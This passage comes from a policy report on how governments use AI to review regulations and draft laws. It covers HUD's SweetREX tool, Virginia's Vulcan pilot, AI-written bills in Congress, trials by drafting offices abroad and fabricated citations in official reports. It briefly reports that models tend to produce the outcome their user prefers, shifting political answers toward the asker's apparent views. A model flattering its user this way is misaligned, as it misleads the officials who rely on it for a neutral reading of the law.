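Both scenarios are hypothetical. The manager's assumption is plausible, however, because Horowitz and Kahn's participants followed advice more often when told that the adviser had been well tested. A ministry may give its staff the impression that the tool has been well tested just by installing it on their computers.

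### Remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is for the official to read the draft and note its problems before she sees any flags. This preserves her own 60% in the opening example. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which slow, deliberate thinking reduced people's tendency to stick to the first suggestion. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered before they received advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show whether the order helped.

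An official who reads the draft before seeing the AI's flags spends as long on it as she would without the tool, and then has to check the flags as well. She may also become attached to her own conclusions. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for an algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. An official who has just decided that a clause is sound may therefore reject a correct flag on it. Researchers could test the trade-off by randomly assigning officials to review the same drafts without a tool, with flags from the start, or with flags after a first reading.

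Another remedy is to show the relevant passages beside each flag. In the emissions experiment, everyone had the table on the screen, and most people caught the copying errors, but fewer than a third caught the figure that did not meet the definitions. Showing two clauses side by side should likewise make an invented quotation easy to spot. But the official may also need the definitions, the exceptions and the aim of the policy to judge whether the clauses conflict.

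Beck and colleagues cite a study in which misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. It may therefore be safer to show officials the clauses first and the model's explanation only on request, though this also needs testing.

Offices can also test their reviewers. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals for "reliance drills", exercises that check whether people depend too much on AI. A drafting office could plant errors in a copy of an old draft, run the tool on it, then remove some of the correct flags and add a few wrong ones. The results would show whether reviewers find unflagged errors and whether they accept wrong flags. Using a copy keeps the planted errors out of the law.

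Drills may be most useful when the tool is accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 200 correct flags in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully, and a drill would give them some failures to find. This reasoning supports drills, but Bengio and colleagues cite no trial in which drills improved anyone's performance.

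Small drills are also poor measures of an individual. If a reviewer finds six of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Finding 60 of 100 would narrow the range to about 50% to 70%. An office could pool results across a team to judge the team's working methods, which would also make staff less likely to see the drill as a threat.

Drafters should do some of their practice without the tool. In a clinical study described by Bengio and colleagues, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after three months of working with AI support. Nobody knows whether drafters would lose skill at a similar rate. If they did, the loss would be hard to notice while the tool was working, because it would flag some of the errors they no longer found.

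The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. The cadets' results are the most promising, but they don't isolate the effect of training because the groups also differed in other ways. Horowitz and Kahn's curve even suggests that a short course could backfire by moving people from little knowledge of AI to a moderate amount, the level at which participants followed its advice most. But the curve compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show how taking a course would change someone's behavior.

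UK Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025) acknowledges that there is little guidance on how to train people to monitor AI. It reports that 70% of government communicators had completed the introductory training for Assist, and that users' confidence in using AI at work improved by 23%. Neither figure shows whether staff caught more mistakes. In the emissions experiment, the people who liked AI most missed more errors, so greater confidence could be a sign of weaker checking. A better measure would be the number of planted errors that staff find before and after the training.

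Accountability is the hardest remedy to judge. Bengio and colleagues list it among the measures that researchers have proposed for older automated systems, and note that any remedy's usefulness depends heavily on context. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a chance to win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference. A prize this small is a poor substitute for professional responsibility, and few participants could expect to win it. But the researchers suggest that participants were already trying hard and were held back by the difficulty of the task. If so, pressure would not help an official who lacks the relevant statute or has an hour to review 50 pages.

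The effect also depends on what officials are accountable for. If managers check only that someone has dealt with every flag, an official can satisfy them without reading the rest of the draft. An official who is responsible for the final text has a reason to read all of it, provided that her managers give her time and let her overrule the tool.

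## AI reviews of existing regulations at HUD and in Virginia

In 2025, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and Virginia each used AI to look for regulations they could cut. Both reviews were part of campaigns with targets for how much to remove, so officials had a reason to accept a proposed deletion even if they doubted it. San Francisco's lawyers, by contrast, had asked city departments which reports they no longer needed.

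HUD's tool came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. DOGE named it SweetREX after its associate Christopher Sweet, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the administration, obtained the slides and the reviewers' instructions through freedom of information requests.

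### How SweetREX reviewed a regulation

SweetREX analysed HUD's regulations one section at a time. According to the documents released as HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the model received each section and the statutes that the regulation cites as its legal authority. The program downloaded those statutes from the official online US Code.

The model checked each section against nine criteria. Four concern legal authority, including whether the section has a clear basis in "the best reading" of the statute. Three concern costs to private parties, small businesses or the national interest. The last two cover sections that merely repeat a statute and sections that treat people differently based on race. DOGE based the criteria on an executive order about deregulation and on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes themselves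 instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

The tool produced a spreadsheet with one row for each section of the regulation. Each row contained a recommendation to keep the section, delete it or delete part of it, along with an explanation. Policy staff recorded their decisions in the spreadsheet, which lawyers could also review. The tool then turned the spreadsheet into a marked-up copy of the regulation and draft legal notices, which the lawyers were supposed to edit. DOGE also planned to have the tool sort public comments and draft the final rule.

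DOGE argued that with the tool, staff would stay in control at every step while software did the slow work. A reviewer can see which sections the model recommends deleting and why, and can overrule it row by row. Reviewers can also exclude a section from the process, for example because another rulemaking already covers it. The heads of the policy group and the lead lawyer sign off on each section, and a reviewer who disagrees with a colleague can mark the conflict for discussion.

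DOGE promised time savings of more than 90%, estimating that lawyers would spend 1.2 hours on each section with the tool instead of 30. These savings included cutting the time for analysing and answering more than 100,000 public comments from ten hours to 12 minutes. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about comment review were "wildly incorrect", because it often took weeks even for rules the department wanted to finish quickly. If so, the tool might save more time than DOGE claimed, but there is also little reason to trust DOGE's estimate of how much human work would remain.

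### Who had to give reasons

The instructions to reviewers describe the proposed eliminations as "the default case". The table shows the instructions for deciding on a whole section.

| Tool's recommendation | Reviewer's decision | Explanation requested |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Delete | None |
| Delete | Keep | Three or four sentences |
| Keep | Keep | None |
| Keep | Delete | About one sentence |

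Staff who agreed with the tool's recommendation had to write something only if they disagreed with its reasoning. Agreeing to a deletion also ended most of the work on that section. A reviewer who kept a section still had to check whether any part of it could be deleted, and had to write another three or four sentences for each clause she wanted to save from a proposed deletion. Under the instructions, a substantive rewrite was a last resort.

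Suppose a reviewer has 100 sections marked for deletion, 20 of which are necessary. If it takes ten minutes to explain why each of the 20 should stay, explaining them all adds more than three hours of writing. If she has time to explain only half, ten necessary sections go to the lawyers marked for deletion, with a record that policy staff agreed. This is more work than the extra step in the emissions experiment, which was only to enter the correct figure.

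The default also affected the official justification for a repeal. US agencies generally have to explain why they are repealing a rule, and SweetREX drafted that explanation. The draft used the model's reasons if the reviewer simply agreed with the tool, and her own if she disagreed. A misreading of the statute could therefore be published in a notice unless a lawyer caught it, and DOGE's estimate allowed lawyers half an hour per section to prepare the notices.

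One argument for a default that favours deletion is that an agency reviewing its own rules may keep them out of habit, as Virginia's regulatory office says its agencies did for years. Requiring a reason to keep a rule counteracts that habit, but it also skews mistakes towards deleting rules that people need. An office could ask for a short reason either way and leave the decision blank until the reviewer has chosen.

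### How a goal in the prompt shapes the output

A model's answer about whether a regulation follows its statute can depend on how the question is worded. Suppose a statute requires landlords to give "reasonable notice" before an inspection, and a regulation sets the notice at 48 hours. The model can accurately answer no if asked whether the statute requires 48 hours, and yes if asked whether the regulation carries out the duty to give reasonable notice. A reviewer who saw only one of these answers would not know how much it depended on the wording.

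This matters for SweetREX because much of what agencies write is detail that a statute leaves out. Under DOGE's criteria, a provision that only repeats the statute is redundant, while one that goes beyond it may be an overreach. A provision avoids both objections only if it adds useful detail within the best reading of the law. A sample in the reviewers' instructions shows that the model checked whether a statute implicitly required a provision. The strictness of that check depended on the prompts.

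DOGE said the prompts were more than 8,000 words long. HUD withheld their text and the contents of a slide titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", so outsiders can't tell whether the prompts told the model to favour deletion in doubtful cases or mentioned a target number. The instructions for human reviewers do set a low bar for deletion, since the goal was to eliminate provisions that "may represent potential overreach".

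Someone familiar with the records request told FedScoop that models tend to produce the outcome their user prefers, so a prompt with a deregulatory aim would lead to more deletions. This is plausible because Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' political answers changed a great deal with the apparent views of the person asking, although they did not test regulatory reviews.

Under the cost criteria, the model has to judge whether a regulation's costs appear to outweigh its benefits, but HUD's slides list only legal texts as inputs for the analysis. DOGE said it would add basic economic estimates later. Without data on who pays and who benefits, the model would have to rely on its training and on whatever the prompt contained about regulation.

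A numerical target adds pressure to delete necessary regulations, even if it never appears in the prompt. Thubron, in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, summarises a July 2025 Washington Post report about a DOGE presentation on the tool. The presentation proposed a list of 100,000 federal regulations to delete, half of the estimated total. If only 200 of an agency's 1,000 sections are unnecessary and it has to delete 500, at most 40% of its deletions can be correct, however good the model is. Staff would have to loosen the criteria or overrule the model to reach the target.

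An elected government may legitimately want fewer rules and use a model to help find rules to cut. The danger is that officials will treat the results as a neutral reading of the law. DOGE encouraged this by telling agencies that the tool's "evidence-backed flags" would protect them in court.

### Speed, errors and results at HUD

HUD staff were working with deletion spreadsheets by early summer 2025. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes an email thread from late May and early June that included the instructions about the default. The email attributes the spreadsheets to "the system", which the group infers was an AI tool. That inference is almost certainly right, because HUD later released the same instructions with the SweetREX slides.

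According to Thubron, the Washington Post reported that the tool had been used for decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections at HUD in under two weeks. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 180 hours, so two or three people could do it in that time. Ten minutes may be enough for a short definition, but finding a legal mistake by the model in a complicated section would take longer, because a reviewer would have to check the section against several statutes.

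One HUD employee said the model had misread legal language in several places and wrongly flagged the regulations' writers as having misunderstood the law. Such errors are hard to catch because they look like the problems the review was meant to find. One employee's account doesn't show how often this happened, though, and a model newer than those of 2025 might make fewer mistakes on the same sections.

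HUD's lawyers were supposed to catch whatever the policy staff missed, but the legal office had lost 39% of its staff, including many managing attorneys, according to a June 2025 Bloomberg report cited in Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026). The loss matters because experienced lawyers are the most likely to know about a statute or court judgment that the spreadsheet leaves out.

It is not known whether HUD changed any rule because of SweetREX. The documents don't show whether it did, and FedScoop's source said the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, doesn't either. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed the tool, and the department's inventory of AI uses doesn't list it. When the Washington Post reported on the wider plan, a White House spokesperson said the work was at an early stage and that no single plan had been approved.

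The federal government has continued to cut regulations. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*, reports that the administration's July 2026 plan targets 702 rules. That is far below 100,000, but the counts may use different units, since one rulemaking can delete many sections. Revell does not connect the plan to DOGE's tool.

### Virginia's pilot

Virginia had been cutting regulations for three years before it used AI. In June 2022, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered state agencies to reduce their regulatory requirements by at least 25% and created the Office of Regulatory Management to oversee the work. The office found 335,511 requirements, counting one each time a regulation required or prohibited an action by someone outside government.

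On 11 July 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin signed Executive Order 51, which launched an "agentic" AI review of the state's regulations (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51*, 2025). Agentic systems carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. The order also requires agencies to use AI in the reviews of existing regulations they must carry out every four years. This requirement applies to reviews after 31 December 2025, and both people and AI should have a role in them, Government Technology reported.

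The work went to Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that spring. Its three-month contract was worth $150,000, according to VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm*. Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, said it had underbid the consultancy Deloitte by a factor of ten. He told VPM News that AI could "supplant the unelected administrative state" and carry out the will of elected officials.

Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* describes how the system compares regulations with the law. The system first collects regulations, statutes and court decisions in one database. AI agents then link each regulatory provision to the statute behind it, look for overlaps, and determine whether the legislature wrote the requirement into the statute or left the details to an agency. Another program updates the database by looking for text that lawmakers or agencies have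 added or removed.

Jones gave the example of a statute that sets a fine of $200 while an agency charges $300 under a law that the state has since repealed. Comparing the two texts can reveal this conflict. But if the statute let the agency set a fine of up to $500, the $300 fine would be lawful. The system therefore has to identify what the legislature delegated before it can determine whether a difference is an error.

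An AI tool can check a regulation against its statute only if it has the right statute. Each Virginia regulation cites at least one law as its authority, but the citations are often incomplete, according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026). They can omit state budget provisions and almost never include federal law. A tool then has to search all of Virginia and federal law, which is slow and "prone to producing false positives".

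For example, a state rule on food inspections might exist because a federal programme requires it. A model given only the state statute could wrongly classify the rule as having no legal basis. The office recommends that agencies add fuller citations, which would make this mistake less likely. SweetREX could have made the same mistake because it obtained its statutes from the citations in HUD's regulations.

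Vulcan's system produced reports for the agencies, which then decided what to cut. Reeve Bull, who directed the office, called the AI "another set of eyes". He told VPM News that the state would still need people to check that the technology reflected elected officials' goals, but that their teams could be much smaller. Smaller teams would save money but leave fewer people to notice a wrong suggestion.

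### What Virginia cut before and after the AI review

In July 2025, Youngkin announced a 26.8% reduction and set a new goal of 35%. The state reported a 35.7% reduction in January 2026. Most of the reduction therefore came before agencies could have acted on the AI's reports.

| | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory requirements cut | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Words cut from guidance documents | 47.9% | 49.7% |
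| Estimated savings per year | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion |

The July figures come from *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Achieving 25% Reduction Target for Regulatory Requirements*, published by the Office of the Governor of Virginia, and the January figures come from the regulatory office's final report. The difference in requirements is 8.9 percentage points, or about 30,000. The AI review could have contributed at most that many cuts after July, and it probably contributed fewer, because agencies were still making cuts they had found themselves. The office doesn't say how many of the 30,000 came from Vulcan's suggestions.

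The AI review seems to have contributed very little to the cuts in guidance documents, which explain how to follow regulations. Vulcan's system scanned every guidance document on the state's regulatory website and suggested shortening most of them by 10% to 50%, but many agencies told the office they did not have time to shorten as many as they wanted. The reduction of almost half came nearly entirely from removing whole documents that agencies considered outdated or unnecessary.

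Government Technology also reported that the tool was expected to help agencies that had not reached the 25% goal. By January, 20 of the 66 agencies were still below it. The health department had cut 0.8% of its requirements and the agriculture department 1.8%. Those agencies may have needed more time or had good reasons to keep their rules, so the AI didn't necessarily fail.

Cary Coglianese, who directs a research programme on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, warned VPM News that such totals can exaggerate deregulation, because a state might cut 25% or 35% of its pages or words without much economic benefit if nobody reads or cares about them any more. Virginia's office also considers page counts crude, so it counts requirements and estimates savings. But its report gives some support to Coglianese's doubts.

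More than 57,000 of the 119,784 requirements that Virginia cut were in outside documents, such as technical standards, that its regulations had required people to follow. Agencies were no longer enforcing many of those documents. Removing them makes it clearer which rules apply, but it may not save anyone much work.

The housing department calculated the building code's reduction differently, in September 2024, before Vulcan existed. It had counted 161,262 requirements in its regulations and found 98.5% of them critical to public health, safety and welfare, so it could not simply delete a quarter. Instead, it estimated that Virginia's changes to a national model code saved $24,102 on the construction of a typical house. It divided this by $93,870, an estimate of what regulation adds to the cost of a new home, and received credit for a 25.7% reduction. If the office applied that percentage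 to all 161,262 requirements, the building code accounts for about 41,000 of the requirements counted as cut, or roughly a third of the state's total.

The 35.7% combines deleted requirements, weaker requirements and an estimate of construction costs, so we can't tell from it how many unnecessary rules anyone found, with or without AI. Making houses cheaper may well be a better result than shortening the code.

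Youngkin left office in January 2026. On her first day, his successor, Abigail Spanberger, issued an executive order asking agencies for regulatory changes that would lower costs, according to a summary from the Office of the Governor of Virginia (2026). It is unclear whether she has kept the AI reviews. The rule requiring AI in four-year reviews had applied for only about two weeks when she took office, so its effect depends almost entirely on her administration.

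### Four differences and similarities

The table compares the two reviews on points that affect how far anyone can trust the results.

| | HUD | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Goal set in advance | DOGE proposed deleting half of all federal regulations | Cut requirements by 25%, then 35% |
| Who had to give reasons | Mainly staff who wanted to keep a rule | Agencies that wanted to change a rule |
| Published measure of accuracy | None | None |
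| Published records | Slides and reviewers' instructions, but not the prompts | Totals for each agency and the counting method, but no figures on the AI's suggestions |

Virginia's goal was lower, and agencies could meet it by making a requirement less strict. Agencies could also miss the goal, as 20 did. Even so, when a target counts requirements, an agency gets credit for accepting a doubtful cut but not for rejecting it.

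The two reviews differed more in how changes had to be justified. Under Youngkin's 2022 order, every change to a regulation or guidance document needs a cost-benefit analysis, and the state must post the analysis publicly online. An agency that accepted a suggestion from Vulcan's system still had to explain the cut. HUD would also have had to publish its reasons, but SweetREX was designed to write them.

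Virginia's office called its pilot "highly successful" without saying how many problems the system flagged, how many were real, or how many led agencies to act. Coglianese wanted governments to compare several models and keep checking their performance, with more scrutiny when the stakes are higher. Either government could have run a basic test at little cost by having lawyers judge a random sample of 200 sections without seeing the tool's answers. If the tool had marked 100 of these for deletion and the lawyers agreed on 60, its precision would be about 60%. The lawyers' judgements on the other 100 would show what the tool had missed.

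HUD could have tested the effect of its default in the same way, by giving some reviewers the original instructions and others a version that asked for one sentence whether they kept or deleted a section. If the first group had deleted many more of the same sections, the difference would have come from the form, not the law.

Publishing the prompts would also let outsiders check the tool. Harper reports in *The Classifieds* that HUD withheld more than 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI on its regulations. HUD argued that prompts fall under a legal exemption for officials' discussions before a decision. Harper, who works for a press freedom group, sees no precedent for this argument and warns that it could be used to hide any policy that involves AI. The argument has some force for a question an employee types while thinking through a problem, but it is much weaker for a standard prompt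 that an agency applies to hundreds of regulations, because that prompt works like a rule for deciding which regulations survive.

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote another DOGE tool to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel, and later published its full prompt. Experts who read the prompt for ProPublica could identify problems from its opening lines. Lavingia acknowledged flaws, blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools, and said he had expected other people to check the tool's list of contracts before anyone made a final decision.

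## How legislative drafting offices use and limit AI

Lavingia assumed that someone else would check the AI's work. That assumption is also common in legislatures, where a drafting office usually does the checking. In the US House of Representatives, this is the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' proposals into bills. In August 2026, Politico reported that the office was struggling with bills that congressional staff and outside groups had written with Claude and ChatGPT. Drafting offices elsewhere have begun to use AI themselves, mostly for supporting tasks rather than for writing the law.

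### AI-written bills in the US House

Politico reporter Owen Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the House's bill-drafting office, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. One person who had advised the office on technology said its lawyers take longer to repair AI-written bills than they would to write them from scratch.

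Some of the errors come from choosing the wrong legal device. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said AI struggles to tell whether money should take the form of a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant. Suppose a sponsor wants to give families $1,000 towards childcare. A credit takes up to $1,000 off the tax a family owes. A deduction takes $1,000 off its taxable income, which saves a family taxed at 22% only $220. A grant also reaches families who owe no tax. A bill using any of these can be clear and consistent, so a tool that looks for contradictions would not find the mistake, and someone has to ask the sponsor what they intend.

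Definitions cause similar trouble. If a bill's definition of "state" covers just the 50 states, people in Washington DC and tribal nations may lose access to the programme it creates. AI-written bills also cite the wrong statutes. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, compared these citations to thousands of software bugs in the law. A rule-based checker can confirm that a cited section exists, but not that it is the right one.

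The account is believable but doesn't show how much extra work AI causes. The comparison with drafting from scratch comes from one anonymous person, and nobody has published timings. Staff who use AI tend not to mention it, so the lawyers may recognise AI text mainly when it is bad. Some of the extra time may also have little to do with AI. Warren Burke, who now heads the office, testified in March 2026 that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer produced it.

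The number of requests rose by only 5.7% over the first 13 months of the current Congress, from 21,979 in the same period of the previous one to 23,239. Politico cited a 72% rise, from 3,271 to 5,623, but that covers only the first 60 days. Over the rest of the 13 months, requests fell by about 6%, from 18,708 to 17,616. If AI is adding to the office's work, it is probably by making each request take longer to handle. Burke's statement that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" was a forecast.

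Much of this effort goes into bills that nobody introduces. In the 118th Congress (2023–2025), the office prepared 30,494 bills, while members introduced 10,564. The office has hired many more attorneys since the 116th Congress, but the average experience of its attorneys has fallen by 22%, and 58% of them have served less than ten years. Newer attorneys may be less likely to notice that a deduction should have been a credit.

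The office has organised a group of staff to evaluate Microsoft's Copilot for work such as legal research. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the office's Comparative Print Suite, pointed out that members and interest groups can write bills with AI while the lawyers who check them can't use commercial AI. The suite shows how a bill would change the US Code, and returns an error if it can't place a change with confidence. Like LawVM in Estonia, it shows the effect of the words in the bill, so it could expose an amendment that doesn't fit the section it cites, but not a sponsor's choice of the wrong kind of tax relief.

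Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that either chamber had voted on. But an AI-generated summary can still influence a vote, because members who read only the summary won't know what it left out. In June, Representative Anna Paulina Luna drew criticism over an amendment summary generated by Claude. She said that most staff use it and that she had told hers to double-check.

Some legislators use AI models to review bills. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes a Vermont legislator named Priestley, who uploads drafts to a model and asks it to examine particular provisions and suggest revisions. When she asked how other states protect the data they hold, the model's answer led her to a California law. She consulted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, before introducing a bill based on that law.

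### Official uses in the UK and Australia

UK officials who draft legislation use AI most often "to check, critique, and otherwise interrogate drafts", according to a minister's written answer to parliament (Thomas-Symonds, 2026, *Cabinet Office*). A lead human drafter remains responsible for each text. The answer does not include the names of the tools, the number of drafts, or any measure of accuracy.

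According to Rigby (2026, *Treasury*), the Treasury does not use AI to draft legislation, although its officials use Copilot and an internal tool, HMT-GPT, in their policy work. The Department for Business and Trade uses AI for initial drafts, summaries and research, and its policy requires a person to approve the output (Dearden, 2026, *Department for Business and Trade*).

The British government also has a tool similar to STARA, the program San Francisco used. The British tool finds duties to report or consult in the statute book but does not indicate whether a duty is useful, according to Hermer (2026), in *Government Departments*. Officials tested it on a small dataset.

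Australia's federal drafting office describes a narrower role for AI. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2026) lists uses in routine administration, non-sensitive internal messages, analysis of information, and summarising or improving internal documents. It does not mention checking bills, though it includes "policy and legal" among the areas where the office uses or may later use AI. The office is still trialling these tools and applies the government's assurance framework to each new use.

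AI may also help before drafting starts. In Loophole (2025), the journal of the Commonwealth's legislative drafters, Roy Lee rates several AI systems on how well they identify the policy questions that officials must settle first. Raising these questions could help with the weak instructions that Michelle Daley blamed for many errors. A question such as "does this apply to people under 18?" is also fairly safe, because the drafter can dismiss a useless one in a few seconds without changing the text.

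### Trials in New Zealand and Italy

New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office (PCO), which drafts the country's legislation, has about 100 staff and no software developers. It wasn't sure where AI would be useful, so it paid companies to build five prototypes at a fixed price of $25,000 each. PCO gave each company a one-sentence description of what a user wanted instead of a long list of requirements, and required the code and research reports to be public. Andy Neale, a deputy chief executive at PCO, described the project at a March 2026 event recorded in the Ministry for Regulation's *AI in action*.

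One prototype writes explanatory notes, which summarise what each clause of a bill does. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes it in a case study written with help from AI. The prototype handles only bills that amend an existing Act. Ordinary software reads the structure of the bill and of the Act it changes, and an AI model then writes a summary of each change. The drafter can edit the summary or ask for another.

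Catalyst, the company that built the tool, first gave the model whole bills, and the results needed a lot of correction. Clearer instructions helped with simple amendments but not enough with long, complex bills. Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI* reports that processing each clause separately worked much better. This fits the CLASH results, where models that read a whole document at once raised far more false flags than a system that judged one pair of clauses at a time.

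Catalyst tried models with between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts during training. Larger models wrote better notes but raised the concern that drafters would trust them too much. Apolitical adds that the larger models' mistakes were harder to catch. Suppose a small model gets 10 of 100 notes wrong and the drafter catches eight, while a large one gets four wrong and she catches two. Two wrong notes remain in either case, so the large model might still save time but would not make the finished notes more accurate.

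Catalyst fine-tuned one of the smallest models on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation and let drafters compare several versions of a note. Comparing versions should make drafters think about which is right, but nobody has published a test of whether it does. Two versions from the same model can contain the same mistake, and a drafter may take their agreement as confirmation.

The trial did not measure how much time the prototype saved. Neale has suggested that halving the time needed to write a note would count as success, but that would not show whether the bills improved. Drafters who write a note themselves have to reread each clause and work out what it does, and may notice mistakes that they could miss if they only edited a model's summary.

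A generated note could also reveal a mistake. In Estonia, a summary based strictly on the 2026 tax rate would have mentioned only games of skill, and anyone who compared it with the sponsors' memorandum could have seen the difference. This works only if the model is not given the memorandum first, since it might repeat the sponsors' description instead of summarising the bill's text.

By March 2026, PCO was developing the explanatory notes prototype for regular use. Another of the five prototypes checked whether drafts followed PCO's plain language guidance. Staff found that other kinds of rules were more important to check, so PCO was turning it into a quality review tool. This tool would be closer to the checkers in Estonia, with the advantage that drafters themselves would choose the rules.

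Italy's lower house invited outside proposals for using generative AI in its *Manifestazione d’interesse per la raccolta di proposte per l’utilizzo dell’intelligenza artificiale generativa*. Prototypes from the Italian project GENAI4LEX-B check bills against existing law, which Ilves's tool in Estonia can't do. No one has reported a measured effect of the prototypes. Useful measures would be the number of conflicts that staff confirmed and corrected before a vote and the number that the prototypes missed and someone found later.

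### Definitions and cross-references

Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office has worked on the technical side of this problem for several years. Its main criticism of language models is that they often fail when an answer depends on applying a definition or following a cross-reference, rather than finding something the text states directly. The office's *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026) repeats this criticism and adds that when a chatbot does seem to have applied a definition, nobody can check whether or how it did so.

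Definitions are difficult partly because many are in another document. In Jersey, as in other Commonwealth countries, an Interpretation Law defines common terms for all other laws, and those laws usually do not mention it. Regulations also use the definitions in the law that authorises them. A model that receives only a draft regulation may therefore give a legally defined word its everyday meaning. A definition normally also covers a word's other grammatical forms, so defining "registration" affects what "register" means.

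By convention, drafters repeat a word, even an undefined one, when they mean the same thing and change it when they mean something different. If one clause fines the "operator" of a ferry and the next fines its "manager", a court may conclude that the words refer to different people. A model that replaces one of these words to make the text read better could change who has to pay the fine. Reviewers should therefore be especially careful with suggestions that look purely stylistic.

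Older tests support the criticism. Perron and Logie (2024) compared ChatGPT with Blawx, a Canadian tool that applies rules a person has written in formal logic. Blawx was accurate and could explain its answers, while ChatGPT made significant errors. When they combined the two, ChatGPT supplied plain language and the answers stayed as accurate as Blawx's. In 2023 and 2024, the Jersey Legislative Drafting Office also tried ChatGPT on an imaginary law about commercial baking. According to the office, ChatGPT was good at suggesting provisions a drafter might not have considered, but its drafting was nowhere near rigorous enough.

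In the newer tests on US tax forms, where boxes refer to each other and to definitions in the instructions, GPT-6 got most returns wrong when it answered directly without web search, but its first attempt at writing a program got nearly all of them right. That result is hard to reconcile with the drafters' claim that models can't reason and only extend existing patterns. Their advice to let a logic program apply the rules still looks sound, and a model can now do much of the work of writing that program.

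A model also does better when software finds the definitions for it. STARA, which does this, did well on the questions about unemployment insurance. Those questions concern what enacted laws provide, so they don't directly test whether a model can find a misused definition in a draft. Researchers could test that by planting errors in drafts, half of them visible in a single clause and half visible only after looking up a definition elsewhere. The difference in recall between the two groups would show how much of Jersey's criticism still applies.

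Some of Jersey's legislative drafters are testing a tool that attaches a pop-up to each defined term, showing the definition and linking to its source. Drafters mark each term by hand as they write. Automatic marking would also catch words that match a defined term but don't carry its meaning, and it could miss other grammatical forms. Unlike a system that flags problems for drafters, this tool requires them to decide what each term means before they see any output. The only evidence so far is the office's impression of its own trial, which is that marking terms by hand keeps drafters alert to definitions and helps reviewers spot errors.

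Jersey's drafting office also tested whether Google's Document AI could learn to identify parts of legislation such as offences. The untrained version made a reasonable start but was inconsistent. It did worse after training on ten examples that people had marked, and the office thinks the model may have adapted too closely to them. New Zealand used 200 examples, but neither office published accuracy figures, so the trials don't show how many are enough. While preparing the Jersey test, people noticed poor drafting habits in older offences, and the office wrote guidance to prevent them.

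In another experiment, Jersey's drafters and the developers of L4, a programming language for law, built an "AI sandwich". A user describes a situation in ordinary words, an AI model extracts the facts, L4 applies the rule, and the model explains the result. The test covered a single subsection of the British Nationality Act. The model was very good at extracting facts, and could tell that "Cayman" meant the Cayman Islands. L4 applied the rule reliably whenever the facts were correct. Most of the problems came when the model explained the result, so a user can get a misleading explanation even when the legal answer is correct.

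### Invented sources in government documents

Citing a work that does not exist is another cross-reference error, and a reviewer can confirm it with more certainty than most other errors of this kind. South Africa's withdrawn AI policy is one example, and two others from 2025 show how people find such references.

In May 2025, a US commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the MAHA report on children's health. Reporters from the news site NOTUS checked its sources and found that seven did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety listed under her name. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the report with a corrected version.

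In the second case, Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department about a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, told the Associated Press that he became suspicious because the report cited a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague but outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000.

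Rudge knew the supposed author's work, but few reviewers can count on having such knowledge. A reviewer without it can still check each reference by searching for the title in a library catalogue or journal database, then confirming that the author, year and publication match. If the reviewer can't find the work, the official who cited it has to produce a copy.

Asking a model whether a reference looks right is a much weaker check than searching for the reference in a database. Invented citations usually look plausible, so a model that judges by appearance may accept them. A model connected to a database can do the search, but the reviewer should be able to open the record it finds, because that record is the evidence.

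Checking a few references is not enough. Six of the 67 citations in the South African policy were fabricated, so someone who checked ten at random would have had about a 36% chance of finding only real ones. Checking all 67 would take less than six hours at five minutes each.

A search shows that a source exists, but not that it supports the claim in the draft. A reviewer still has to read the relevant passage, which a model could help locate in a long paper.

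### Rules on AI in rule-making

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not systems that help a ministry or parliament write it. The same software could therefore be high-risk in a court but not in a drafting office. Nicoletta Rangone and Luca Megale criticise this gap in *Risks Without Rights?* (2025), arguing that AI in law- and rule-making can affect people's rights.

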